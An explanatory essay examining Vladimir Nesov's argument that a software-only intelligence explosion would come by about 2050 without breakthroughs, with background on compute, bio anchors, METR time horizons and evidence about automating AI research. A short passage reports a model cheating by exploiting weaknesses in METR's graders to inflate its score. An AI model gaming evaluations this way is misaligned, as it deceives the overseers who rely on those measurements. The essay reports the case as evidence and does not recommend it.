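# The latest date for a software-only intelligence explosion if AI advances without breakthroughs

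## What a software-only intelligence explosion is and what it means to bound its date

A software-only intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. It could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including invention. None has happened, and researchers disagree about whether one is possible. Those who think it is usually ask when it will most likely come, but one can also ask how late it could come if nobody finds a fundamentally new way to build AI and the field only scales up and refines its current methods. In the online essay *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026), Vladimir Nesov puts this latest date at about 2050. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the building of better AI by AI.

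### Compute, software and the loop between them

AI developers make progress by using more computing power, or compute, and by improving software. The compute of a chip or data centre is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), and that of a training run in total operations (FLOP). Software here means nearly everything else, including the design of the neural network, the algorithm that trains it, the training data, and the code that lets a finished model browse the web or work with other models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this distinction in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their example of progress from compute is GPT-3, which was basically a larger GPT-2. For software, they cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Developers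 can use such a gain to train an equally capable model with less compute, or to train a more capable one.

If AI systems did the software research themselves, each success would also make them better researchers. The statistician I. J. Good (1959) described this idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, writing that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives his better-known version of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn.

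The argument makes it plausible that there would be a next machine, but not that each machine would arrive sooner than the last. It also doesn't specify what hardware the machines would run on. If every improvement required a new generation of chips, the loop could go no faster than chip production. Eth and Davidson therefore assume that hardware stops growing at the moment AI can do all of AI research. They don't expect this to happen, but the assumption lets them examine whether the loop would run on software improvements alone. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on the same software loop because a company can use improved software in its research almost at once, while better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction.

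Even on fixed hardware, an enormous AI workforce could run, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a model needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work. That would equal the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more compute to run than today's, which may well be false at first. Forethought considers a case in which the first such systems have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, until better software made them more efficient.

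Whether such a workforce's progress would speed up or slow down depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Eth and Davidson show this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months, 4.5 months and so on, and progress slows. If each takes one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would take only 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, though real progress would hit physical limits long before that many doublings. The threshold is a factor of exactly two. Economists express it in terms of the returns to research effort, r, and progress on fixed hardware accelerates only if r is above 1.

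### Four dates that are easy to confuse

Automated coding is the least demanding of the milestones people mean by "AI building AI". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Automated AI research demands more, because somebody also has to choose the directions, pick the experiments and learn from the results. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly where a company would sooner fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team and no AI. The gap between coding and research shows up in figures that Chan and colleagues take from Anthropic. AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026. In August, they completed 26% of its research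 and development work with only high-level human supervision. (That was up from 1% in March, so the gap may not last.)

The date of a software-only explosion is the date on which acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI systems keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. AI already speeds up AI research, but with human researchers at work and new data centres opening. Lifland and colleagues pass on an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Chan and colleagues define an explosion a little more strictly, requiring both self-sustaining acceleration and the compression of years of progress into months or less.

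Superintelligence is a level of ability, and could come long after the acceleration starts. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines it as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model's simulations range from superintelligence a few months after research is automated to progress that stalls unless compute increases. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, put a 30% chance on getting from automated coding to superintelligence within a year and 60% within three years, which leaves 40% for longer or never.

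So we may learn little about one of these dates from news about another. Lifland and colleagues now think automated AI research will probably arrive in 2027. Even if they are right, Nesov could also be right that the explosion might not come until 2050, since *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* allows about two decades between the two events.

### What an upper bound is

An upper bound on a date is a date by which the event must have happened for any values of the unknown quantities within chosen limits. Let D be the date of the explosion, and suppose it depends on inputs x, such as how many chips the world makes, how fast factories can multiply, and how much research a discovery takes. Then T is an upper bound if D(x) ≤ T for every x within the limits, so the bound depends on which limits are chosen.

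A strict bound would have to cover everything that could possibly happen. Nobody has one for the intelligence explosion, and nobody will get one, because wars or permanent bans are possible, and software progress might always fizzle. In such worlds D is infinite. A conditional bound is more achievable because it covers only the cases that satisfy some stated assumptions. A critic can attack it by finding a case that meets the assumptions but runs late, or by arguing that the assumptions are too generous to be interesting. Nesov's bound is conditional. The essay puts the explosion no later than 2050. In the discussion below it, Nesov says that it won't be happening after 2060 "without a ban/pause or another disruption", which adds ten years of slack and names the main exception.

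A high percentile of a forecast is weaker than a bound, though the two can look alike. A forecaster whose 95th percentile is 2050 still gives a 5% chance that the event will happen after 2050 or never.

A valid bound has to use, for every input, the value that makes the date latest. Suppose three stages must happen one after another, and each will probably take four years and cannot take more than ten. A sensible best guess for the total is about twelve years, and the bound is thirty. Using ten years for two stages and four for the third gives twenty-four, which is a pessimistic guess rather than a bound, because the third stage could also take ten.

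A properly set bound will almost certainly be later than the actual date. If each of the three stages has a one-in-ten chance of taking its full ten years, and the stages are independent, the chance that all three do so is one in a thousand. But they may not be independent. A long recession could slow chips, factories and research together, and the chance would then be closer to one in ten.

A median tells us very little about the latest date, because half the probability lies after it and can extend over any length of time. In December 2025, Lifland's median for automated coding was mid-2032, with a 10th percentile of 2027 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, run with his own parameters, gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He then adjusted for data shortages and for mistakes in the model that he couldn't identify, which moved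 the median later by about a year and a half and the 90th percentile by twenty-three years. Forecasters' medians have since moved much earlier, but the late percentiles are more relevant to the latest date.

### An earlier attempt: the computation that evolution used

The best-known attempt to set a latest date for AI's arrival is the evolution anchor in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI is transformative AI, which Cotra associates with a rise in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. A software-only explosion is a different event, but the same method can be applied to it. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020, and when anyone could afford that much. She based her guesses about the amount on biology. The largest, the evolution anchor, was the total computation in the nervous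 systems of all animals since the first neurons.

Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra estimated that most of their neural computation happened in tiny creatures like nematode worms, with about 10²¹ of them alive at any time and each performing about 10⁴ operations a second. That makes 10²⁵ operations a second, and 10⁴¹ in total. Training AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program, took about 10²³ operations, the most of any training run in 2019.

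This should be a ceiling because natural selection produced human intelligence by blind search, and engineers ought to do at least as well with the same amount of computation. Cotra adds that evolution wasted much of its computation. Population sizes depended on how much food a habitat provided, not on what would make the search efficient, and survival is a noisy test of ability. By her figures, training AlphaStar took less computation than one second of evolution and produced a system much more capable than a primitive jellyfish.

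Even so, Cotra did not treat 10⁴¹ as a strict bound. She gave about a 10% chance that the true requirement was larger, and said that 25% would be defensible, because the training methods of 2020 might get stuck where natural selection did not. In her forecast, that 10% became a 10% chance of no transformative AI this century. So the evolution anchor works like a high percentile of her estimate, roughly the 90th.

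This figure may be too low. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* criticises Cotra's choice of upper bound in particular. The figure counts the computation done by brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. How much that adds depends on how detailed the environment has to be. Spending 10²⁵ operations a second on it would only double the total, and would provide about two trillion operations a second for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface, which a consumer graphics card can supply. But if each of the 10²¹ worms needed surroundings that took 10¹¹ operations a second to simulate, the total would rise about ten-million-fold, to 10⁴⁸. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Also, only a planet where evolution produced intelligent life has anyone to make the estimate, so evolution on Earth may, by luck, have been unusually quick.

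Turning an upper bound on the compute required into a latest date also requires a lower bound on how fast computing grows. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, which funded Cotra's report, relied on her projection that as much computation as all animals in history performed would be affordable by 2100. He put the chance of transformative AI by that year at only two in three, because data, training environments and other obstacles might delay it even with more than enough compute. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist went further and argued that the whole model was little more than the assumption that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computing, would continue indefinitely.

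As a best guess, the report has held up poorly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, it gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander traced most of the error to a single input. Cotra had assumed, largely from one paper about image recognition, that software efficiency improved by about 30% a year, but the real figure was closer to 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective compute (hardware growth times software efficiency) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

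Underestimating progress would badly distort a median estimate, but it only makes an upper bound later than necessary. An upper bound can be wrong if it overestimates progress, for example because growth in computing stops earlier than assumed.

### Why assume that there will be no breakthrough

Today's leading AI systems are large language models built with pretraining (learning to predict vast amounts of text and other data) and reinforcement learning (practising tasks and learning from graded results). The no-breakthrough assumption is that AI advances only by scaling and refining these models and training methods. A breakthrough here means a new method that removes a basic limit of present systems. The usual example of such a limit is that a model, unlike a human employee, does not lastingly learn new skills while people are using it, so it cannot gain them until the next round of training.

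Nesov does not expect the assumption to hold. In the comments on the essay, he gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032. Several readers were baffled that he could hold that view and also write about 2050. One objected that two decades without a substantial new idea would be the longest gap between major advances since the invention of flight. Nesov replied that such a gap is "not too unlikely", and that this is enough to make it worth considering.

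The reply is sound because a bound has to use the unfavourable value of each input. No one can say when a breakthrough will come, but one would nearly always bring the explosion forward, so the unfavourable assumption is that none arrives. (An exception would be a discovery so alarming that governments banned further work, which the condition about bans already covers.) Karnofsky defends Cotra's method along the same lines. Her model "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error. He thinks they almost certainly won't, but still finds the model useful for estimating the date by which transformative AI should have been built. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a severe critic of Cotra's report, objected that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find better ones first. This is a good objection to 2052 as a best guess but not as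 a latest date, because better methods would only bring transformative AI sooner.

The assumption of no breakthroughs needs careful wording because, in Nesov's account, the explosion itself begins with an invention. He sets aside early, lucky discoveries, whose timing nobody can predict. He still expects AI systems built with present methods to find the missing ideas eventually, once they have enough compute to do what would otherwise take centuries of research.

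## The argument that it comes by about 2050

Nesov reaches 2050 by a roundabout route. AI systems take over AI research, but this speeds up progress much less than people usually expect. The real speed-up comes later, from hardware, because the same systems run robots that build more robots and eventually far more chips. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* packs the argument into a few dense paragraphs, which come down to six premises:

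1. Present methods are enough to automate AI research, and will do so between 2028 and 2032.
2. The resulting systems reason fast but learn slowly, so they invent fundamentally new methods little sooner than people would.
3. Growth in the world's AI compute slows from 2028, and slows sharply from about 2032.
4. Within two or three years the systems make robots useful for most kinds of work, and over the next three to five years industry converts to building robots.
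5. Robot-run industry then doubles every year, so compute grows about 1,000-fold in ten years.
6. With that much compute, AI systems do centuries' worth of research in months and find the missing methods.

The explosion waits for a thousandfold increase in hardware, but it still counts as software-only because Nesov thinks the extra hardware is needed only to find the missing methods. The most important of these is online learning, which means continuously acquiring lasting new skills during use. A system with online learning could keep improving its own software without more chips, and Nesov thinks today's compute would already be enough for it.

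### Why automating research would not be enough

The traditional argument for a fast takeoff is that chips are faster than brains, so once an AI system can do AI research at all, it should soon do it much faster than people. Nesov replies that this leaves out the difference between reasoning and learning. By his figures, language models reason at 100 to 1,000 times human speed, but each round of lasting learning takes weeks or months.

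He uses "prosaic recursive self-improvement" to mean AI systems running that whole process with present methods. Without human help, they would look for subjects in which the current model is weak, write practice tasks and automatic graders for those subjects, and train the next model on them. But human labour isn't the main bottleneck, because much of the time is spent waiting for computers to finish a training run, and an AI doing the research would have to wait just as long.

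Slow learning holds back invention because each inventor usually goes one step beyond what people already understand, and the next inventor starts from there. Nesov allows that a very clever model might take longer steps than a person. But if it can't absorb a discovery until the next round of training, it can't quickly make many discoveries that build on one another.

The argument needs this premise, as a commenter on the online post *Beliefs and position mid 2026* explains. If language models fell short of superintelligence but could learn as fast as they reason, a model 100 times faster than people could do theoretical research 100 times faster. It could then use the results to improve AI and become smarter as well as faster.

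The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. That is at least as early as Nesov's starting date, but Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks automated research will compress a great deal of progress into one year. The gap between 2030 and 2050 therefore comes mostly from different assumptions about how fast automated researchers could learn and invent, rather than about when they arrive.

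One reader raised Patel's related argument that even the judgement needed to pick promising experiments may be trainable, for instance by rewarding a model for predicting whether an improvement to a small model will also work on one a hundred times larger. Nesov replied that better judgement doesn't help much if the model can learn from the results only as fast as new models are built.

Nesov argues that shortening the training cycle would take a far larger supply of compute. Using smaller models would not work, because even the largest current models are probably not quite good enough to learn the whole job. Special chips that run models faster would not help either, because they do not reduce the number of operations that the work requires.

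### The detour through robots

Nesov doesn't think the chip industry can provide it. In *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), he estimates that a leading AI company's computing hardware will draw 3 or 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026, 10 at the end of 2027 and 40 at the end of 2030. Growth would fall from about threefold a year to about 1.6-fold. From around 2032, companies would retire old chips nearly as fast as they installed new ones. He attributes the limit mainly to the supply of the EUV lithography machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

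He estimates that the largest model of 2031 would take about 10 gigawatts of chips to train. Training it 1,000 times faster would take 10,000 gigawatts, which is more electricity than the world generates today. No AI company could buy that much in the 2030s, however rich it was.

Without robots, the argument would give no date, because the AIs doing research learn slowly and compute grows slowly. Nesov therefore adds an industrial explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing growth of physical production that begins once robots and AI can build more robots and factories. He models its start on the car industry and on the data-centre boom that followed ChatGPT. Once AI makes robots useful for nearly everything, demand far exceeds supply, and manufacturers reorganise to meet it. The data-centre boom took five or six years to use up the spare capacity of its supply chains, and he estimates three to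 five years for robots.

By then, the robot industry would be about as large as today's car industry, which takes in two to three trillion dollars a year. It could support as much chip production as human industry does. Nesov starts counting the yearly doublings only at this point, because human labour would no longer limit growth. Ten doublings multiply output by 1,024.

Slow learning is a problem for this stage too. The AI systems would have to solve many unfamiliar engineering problems before robots could do most jobs, and Nesov expects this to take many rounds of model-building. If a round takes one to three months, two to three years allows 8 to 36 rounds. So the argument requires the systems to learn fast enough to master robotics in that time, but too slowly to discover a better way of learning. This is possible, because robotics may mostly need known techniques and a lot of practice,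 while online learning may need a new idea. But the more the argument relies on slow learning, the harder it is to be confident that robots could do most jobs within two to three years.

In the final step, Nesov assumes that 1,000 times as much compute would make each training cycle 1,000 times shorter, so a three-month run would take about two hours. This is a strong assumption. Extra chips are easiest to use for training more models in parallel, but learning is slow because its steps happen in sequence. If speed grew only with the square root of compute, 1,000 times as much compute would make the cycle about 32 times faster.

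### Adding up the dates

| Stage | Time it takes | Strict sum | Nesov's dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research automated | starting point | 2028–2032 | 2028–2032 |
| Robots widely useful | 2–3 years | 2030–2035 | 2030–2034 |
| Robot industry matches human industry | 3–5 years | 2033–2040 | 2034–2039 |
| Compute up 1,000-fold | 10 years | 2043–2050 | 2044–2050 |

The earliest date is 2028 + 2 + 3 + 10 = 2043, and the latest is 2032 + 3 + 5 + 10 = 2050. Some of Nesov's own dates differ from these sums by a year, but his latest date is also 2050, and only the latest date matters for an upper bound. He starts the last stage in 2039 rather than 2040, which gives it eleven years. The extra year is useful because the robot industry would need some time to reach yearly doubling.

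In the discussion below the essay, he calls 2040 to 2045 likely for this scenario and 2050 "extremely likely". He doesn't expect the discovery to take until the very end of the last stage, because research accumulates while compute is still growing. If research speed is proportional to compute, and compute doubles every year, then after T years AI systems will have done (2ᵀ − 1) / ln 2 years' worth of research at the starting pace. That is about 100 years' worth after six years and nearly 1,500 after ten. If doubling starts between 2034 and 2039, a discovery that needs 100 years' worth of research arrives between 2040 and 2045.

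The same formula explains why Nesov says that his outer limit of 2060 doesn't depend on how long the basic research takes. As long as the doubling continued, a discovery ten times as hard, needing 1,000 years of research, would take only about three years longer.

Nesov does not derive the 2060 figure stage by stage, but the extra decade would allow for slower industrial growth. If robot-run industry doubled every two years instead of every year, ten doublings from 2040 would end in 2060. That would leave no room for a late start or for research that speeds up less than compute grows.

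The argument makes an exception for bans and other disruptions. One reader who accepted the reasoning said that regulations must let robots multiply on the necessary scale and that there must be no world war. It is far from certain that both conditions will hold over the next few decades. A longer wait also makes such a disruption more likely. In a comment on the post *Sparks of RSI?* (2026), Nesov says that a lasting ban or pause becomes more likely if AI has not reached general human ability by 2035 to 2045, because attitudes around the world might change. His 2050 scenario is different, since it has slow-learning general AI by 2032. But people would spend much of the following two decades watching that AI take over their industries, and they might well decide to stop it.

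### A latest date, not a forecast

Nesov gives takeoff an even chance by 2032, before the robot industry in his scenario starts doubling every year. In a comment on *Sparks of RSI?*, he gives a similar forecast for general AI, with a median of 2032 or 2033 and a chance of about 10% a year until then, falling afterwards as compute growth slows. Most of this probability comes from unknown breakthroughs and from scaling achieving more than anyone could have predicted, both of which the 2050 argument deliberately excludes. After confusion among his readers, he conceded that he should have framed 2050 as an upper bound from the start.

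Nesov had defended this way of reasoning in a 2024 comment in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*. He recommended treating most ideas as "exploratory engineering rather than forecasting", which means asking whether something can happen separately from whether it will. His example was a world full of human-level AI, as described by the researcher Carl Shulman. Nesov thought most of it would never happen, because superintelligence would come first, but he still took it as a strong argument that human-level AI could drive rapid industrial growth.

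Similarly, Nesov expects superintelligence to arrive before the end of the two decades that the 2050 argument describes. But *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* ends by calling 2050 an upper bound on when superintelligence becomes feasible. For 2050 to be an upper bound on when it arrives, people must also build the robots and chips and let AI systems use them for this research. It would be safe to assume this for most profitable technologies, but here a ban would prevent it.

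### What happens if a premise fails

The argument assumes slow learning and slow growth in compute, which are unfavourable assumptions of the kind needed to set a latest date. But it also makes the favourable assumptions that present methods will automate AI research by 2032, that robots will follow within a few years, and that robot-run industry will double every year. Nesov states the first and last of these as conditions. The conclusion is therefore roughly that superintelligence will arrive by 2050 if AI advances enough to run the economy in the 2030s. The argument doesn't give a latest date if AI falls short of that.

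Some failures would only delay the explosion. If robots become useful two years late, or industry takes two years longer to convert, the end date moves by two years. Slower doubling would cause a longer delay, because each extra month in the doubling time adds ten months over ten doublings. If the models of 2032 turn out to be slightly too weak to automate AI research, the delay could also be long, because compute will by then be growing too slowly to allow another large increase in scale soon.

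Some of Nesov's other assumptions could be wrong in ways that would make the explosion come earlier, which would not threaten the bound. AI systems might learn faster than he supposes, or chip production might keep growing quickly. Better software might also speed up its own improvement, as Eth and Davidson think possible. That could bring the explosion much earlier, because their feedback loop needs no robots. Most of the objections from Nesov's readers also point to an earlier date. One reader expected investors to mass-produce robots before they were profitable, just as investors have poured money into data centres. Another expected people and language models to solve the memory problem fairly soon.

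The bound no longer holds if present methods never automate AI research and no breakthrough replaces them, because there would then be no AI to run the factories. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) explored a similar scenario. He was then unsure whether reinforcement learning gave models new abilities or mostly brought out ones they already had. If it mostly brought out existing abilities, and the models of about 2030 still fell short, he thought further progress might take decades. He didn't particularly expect this, but couldn't confidently rule it out. The post mentions 2050 only as the time by which training compute might repeat this decade's growth, and it neither gives nor implies a latest date for takeoff.

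By early 2026, he had become more confident in reinforcement learning because fairly small models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and language models had solved some open technical problems. He concluded that the method was probably enough to teach the deep skills that general AI requires. The 2026 argument adds the robots, which could restart growth in compute.

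An industrial explosion that stops early would also be a serious problem for the argument. Suppose shortages or regulation halt it after five doublings, when compute has grown 32-fold. A discovery that needs 1,000 years of research at the starting pace would then take about three more decades, and one that needs 10,000 years would take about three centuries. The latest date would again depend on how hard the discovery is, which nobody knows.

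Finally, the missing methods may not exist. One reader suggested to Nesov that AI might learn what it can from biology, become mildly superintelligent, and then run into diminishing returns. Nesov replied that online learning alone should be enough, because a system that could quickly build on its own discoveries would go on to find more efficient designs. People learn continuously, so online learning must be physically possible, but this doesn't guarantee that a machine with the same ability could accelerate its own progress. That would require the returns to research effort to stay above 1 on fixed hardware, and no amount of robot-built compute can ensure that they do.

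## Whether present methods are enough to automate AI research

Nesov's timeline starts when AI systems can build their own successors without human help, which he expects between 2028 and 2032. Evidence from 2026 makes that range plausible, and some of it points to the early end. But most of this evidence comes from tasks that a computer can grade, and much research can't be graded that way.

### How practice could fill the gaps

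In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. People write tasks and graders slowly, so in Nesov's prosaic recursive self-improvement, the current model writes them for the next model.

A model can set problems that it can't solve. It could take a working program, add a subtle bug and ask the next model to find it, with the program's original tests as the grader. A model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. If it succeeds with probability p, the variance of its scores is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. As the model improves, it needs harder tasks, which the same process can supply.

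AI research suits this kind of training better than most work. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can quickly test a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress, while in biology they might have to wait for slow and noisy experiments. But grading is a weak point, because it can take months to learn whether a research direction is good, and careless grading rewards cheating.

METR came close to testing this loop directly when it asked models to design new evaluations and had its researchers score them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. METR's standard may also be stricter than the loop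 requires, since a model could still learn something from thousands of mediocre practice tasks.

### How long a task AI can finish

The most widely used measure of progress towards automated research is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

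P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. At t = h the chance of success is one half. This doesn't mean that the agent is equally unreliable on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

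Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the figure was about one hour.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error would have little effect on forecast dates, because at the current pace horizons grow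 by a factor of 2.3 in just over four months.

Cheating can distort the level much more. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The two results differ by over 16 months of progress. The model had found weaknesses in METR's graders, and a model might also find weaknesses in graders written by another model.

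### Whether AI can choose the experiments

METR's tasks come with a clear goal, but a researcher also has to decide what to try. Chan and colleagues cite research in which language models were, in some situations, more accurate than human experts at predicting which ideas would succeed.

Anthropic tested models for the same skill using its own researchers' work. *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments, from sessions between January and March 2026, when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another model, which knew how the session had ended, acted as judge and compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. The judge preferred the proposal 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so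 the rise is more informative than the percentages themselves.

In another experiment, Anthropic's agents studied how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the strong model's performance under weak supervision and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

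These results suggest that present methods can teach a model to choose good experiments. The tests didn't measure whether a model can choose which problem to work on, because people made that choice in all of them.

### What the companies see in their own work

AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI systems complete with only high-level supervision has grown even faster, reaching 26% in August.

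Neither number translates directly into faster progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI multiplied their output by four, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, thought a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

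METR later got much closer access to Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates a roughly twofold speed-up. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

A small randomised trial avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, a model released about four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial was a pilot, and its task had an unusually clear score.

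OpenAI's account is more useful for seeing where people are still needed. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. However, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and high-level planning was a very small part of the agents' work.

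### Clean tasks and real research

METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can score them. The human completion times come from people who are new to each task, like new hires or freelance contractors, so someone who knew the project would often be quicker. METR treats benchmark results as a rough upper limit on real-world ability, because agents rarely do as well in practice. In software engineering, for example, Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2026) found in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of real bug reports.

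OpenAI's November update, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), can be used to estimate the size of this gap. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If METR's type of curve fits these numbers, the agents' time horizon on OpenAI's real work rose from a bit under one hour to a bit over two. The October figure is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours, and the rise implies a doubling time of about five months rather than 3.6. The estimate is rough because it rests on four percentages and on OpenAI's guesses about how long people would take. Still, it suggests that agents' performance on real research is about a year behind the benchmark and improving somewhat more slowly.

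Performance is also very uneven. OpenAI put its agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A research loop that has to run without people will stop at its weakest step, so a high average success rate isn't enough.

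### Extending the trend to whole projects

Chan and colleagues note that time horizons doubled about every seven months at first, but have doubled about every three months since 2024. They extrapolate that if the faster pace continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will complete tasks that take several months. More recent figures give a similar result. A time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 1,050 hours by mid-2028, or roughly six months of full-time work.

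This assumes that the trend will hold for another 18 months, that benchmark tasks fairly represent research projects, and that succeeding half the time is good enough. Relaxing the second assumption makes the largest difference. If the task length agents can handle instead starts at a little over two hours and doubles every five months, as OpenAI's figures suggest, it would not reach 1,000 hours until mid-2030, two years later than the published extrapolation but still within Nesov's window.

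The AI Futures Project's timelines model includes two further uncertainties: how long a horizon automated coding requires, and whether each doubling of the horizon is as hard as the last. The required horizon could be far longer than any real project, because an AI needs a large margin on clean tasks to succeed at messy ones. The project's forecasters think doublings may get easier, because going from one-year to two-year tasks might take fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Also, an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon's growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

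The model relates horizons to effective compute, but a simpler version in calendar time shows how much depends on these choices. It starts from 27 hours in November 2026:

| Horizon required | Each doubling takes 7 months | Each takes 3.6 months | Each takes 10% less time than the last, starting at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2030 | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2028 |
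| 100 working years | Spring 2034 | Autumn 2030 | Early 2029 |

Faster-than-exponential growth brings automation forward by only about five months if one working year is enough, but by more than a year and a half if the requirement is 100 years. Past data help only a little in choosing between the columns. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The doubling time has since roughly halved, but this could be a single change of pace rather than the start of a continuing acceleration.

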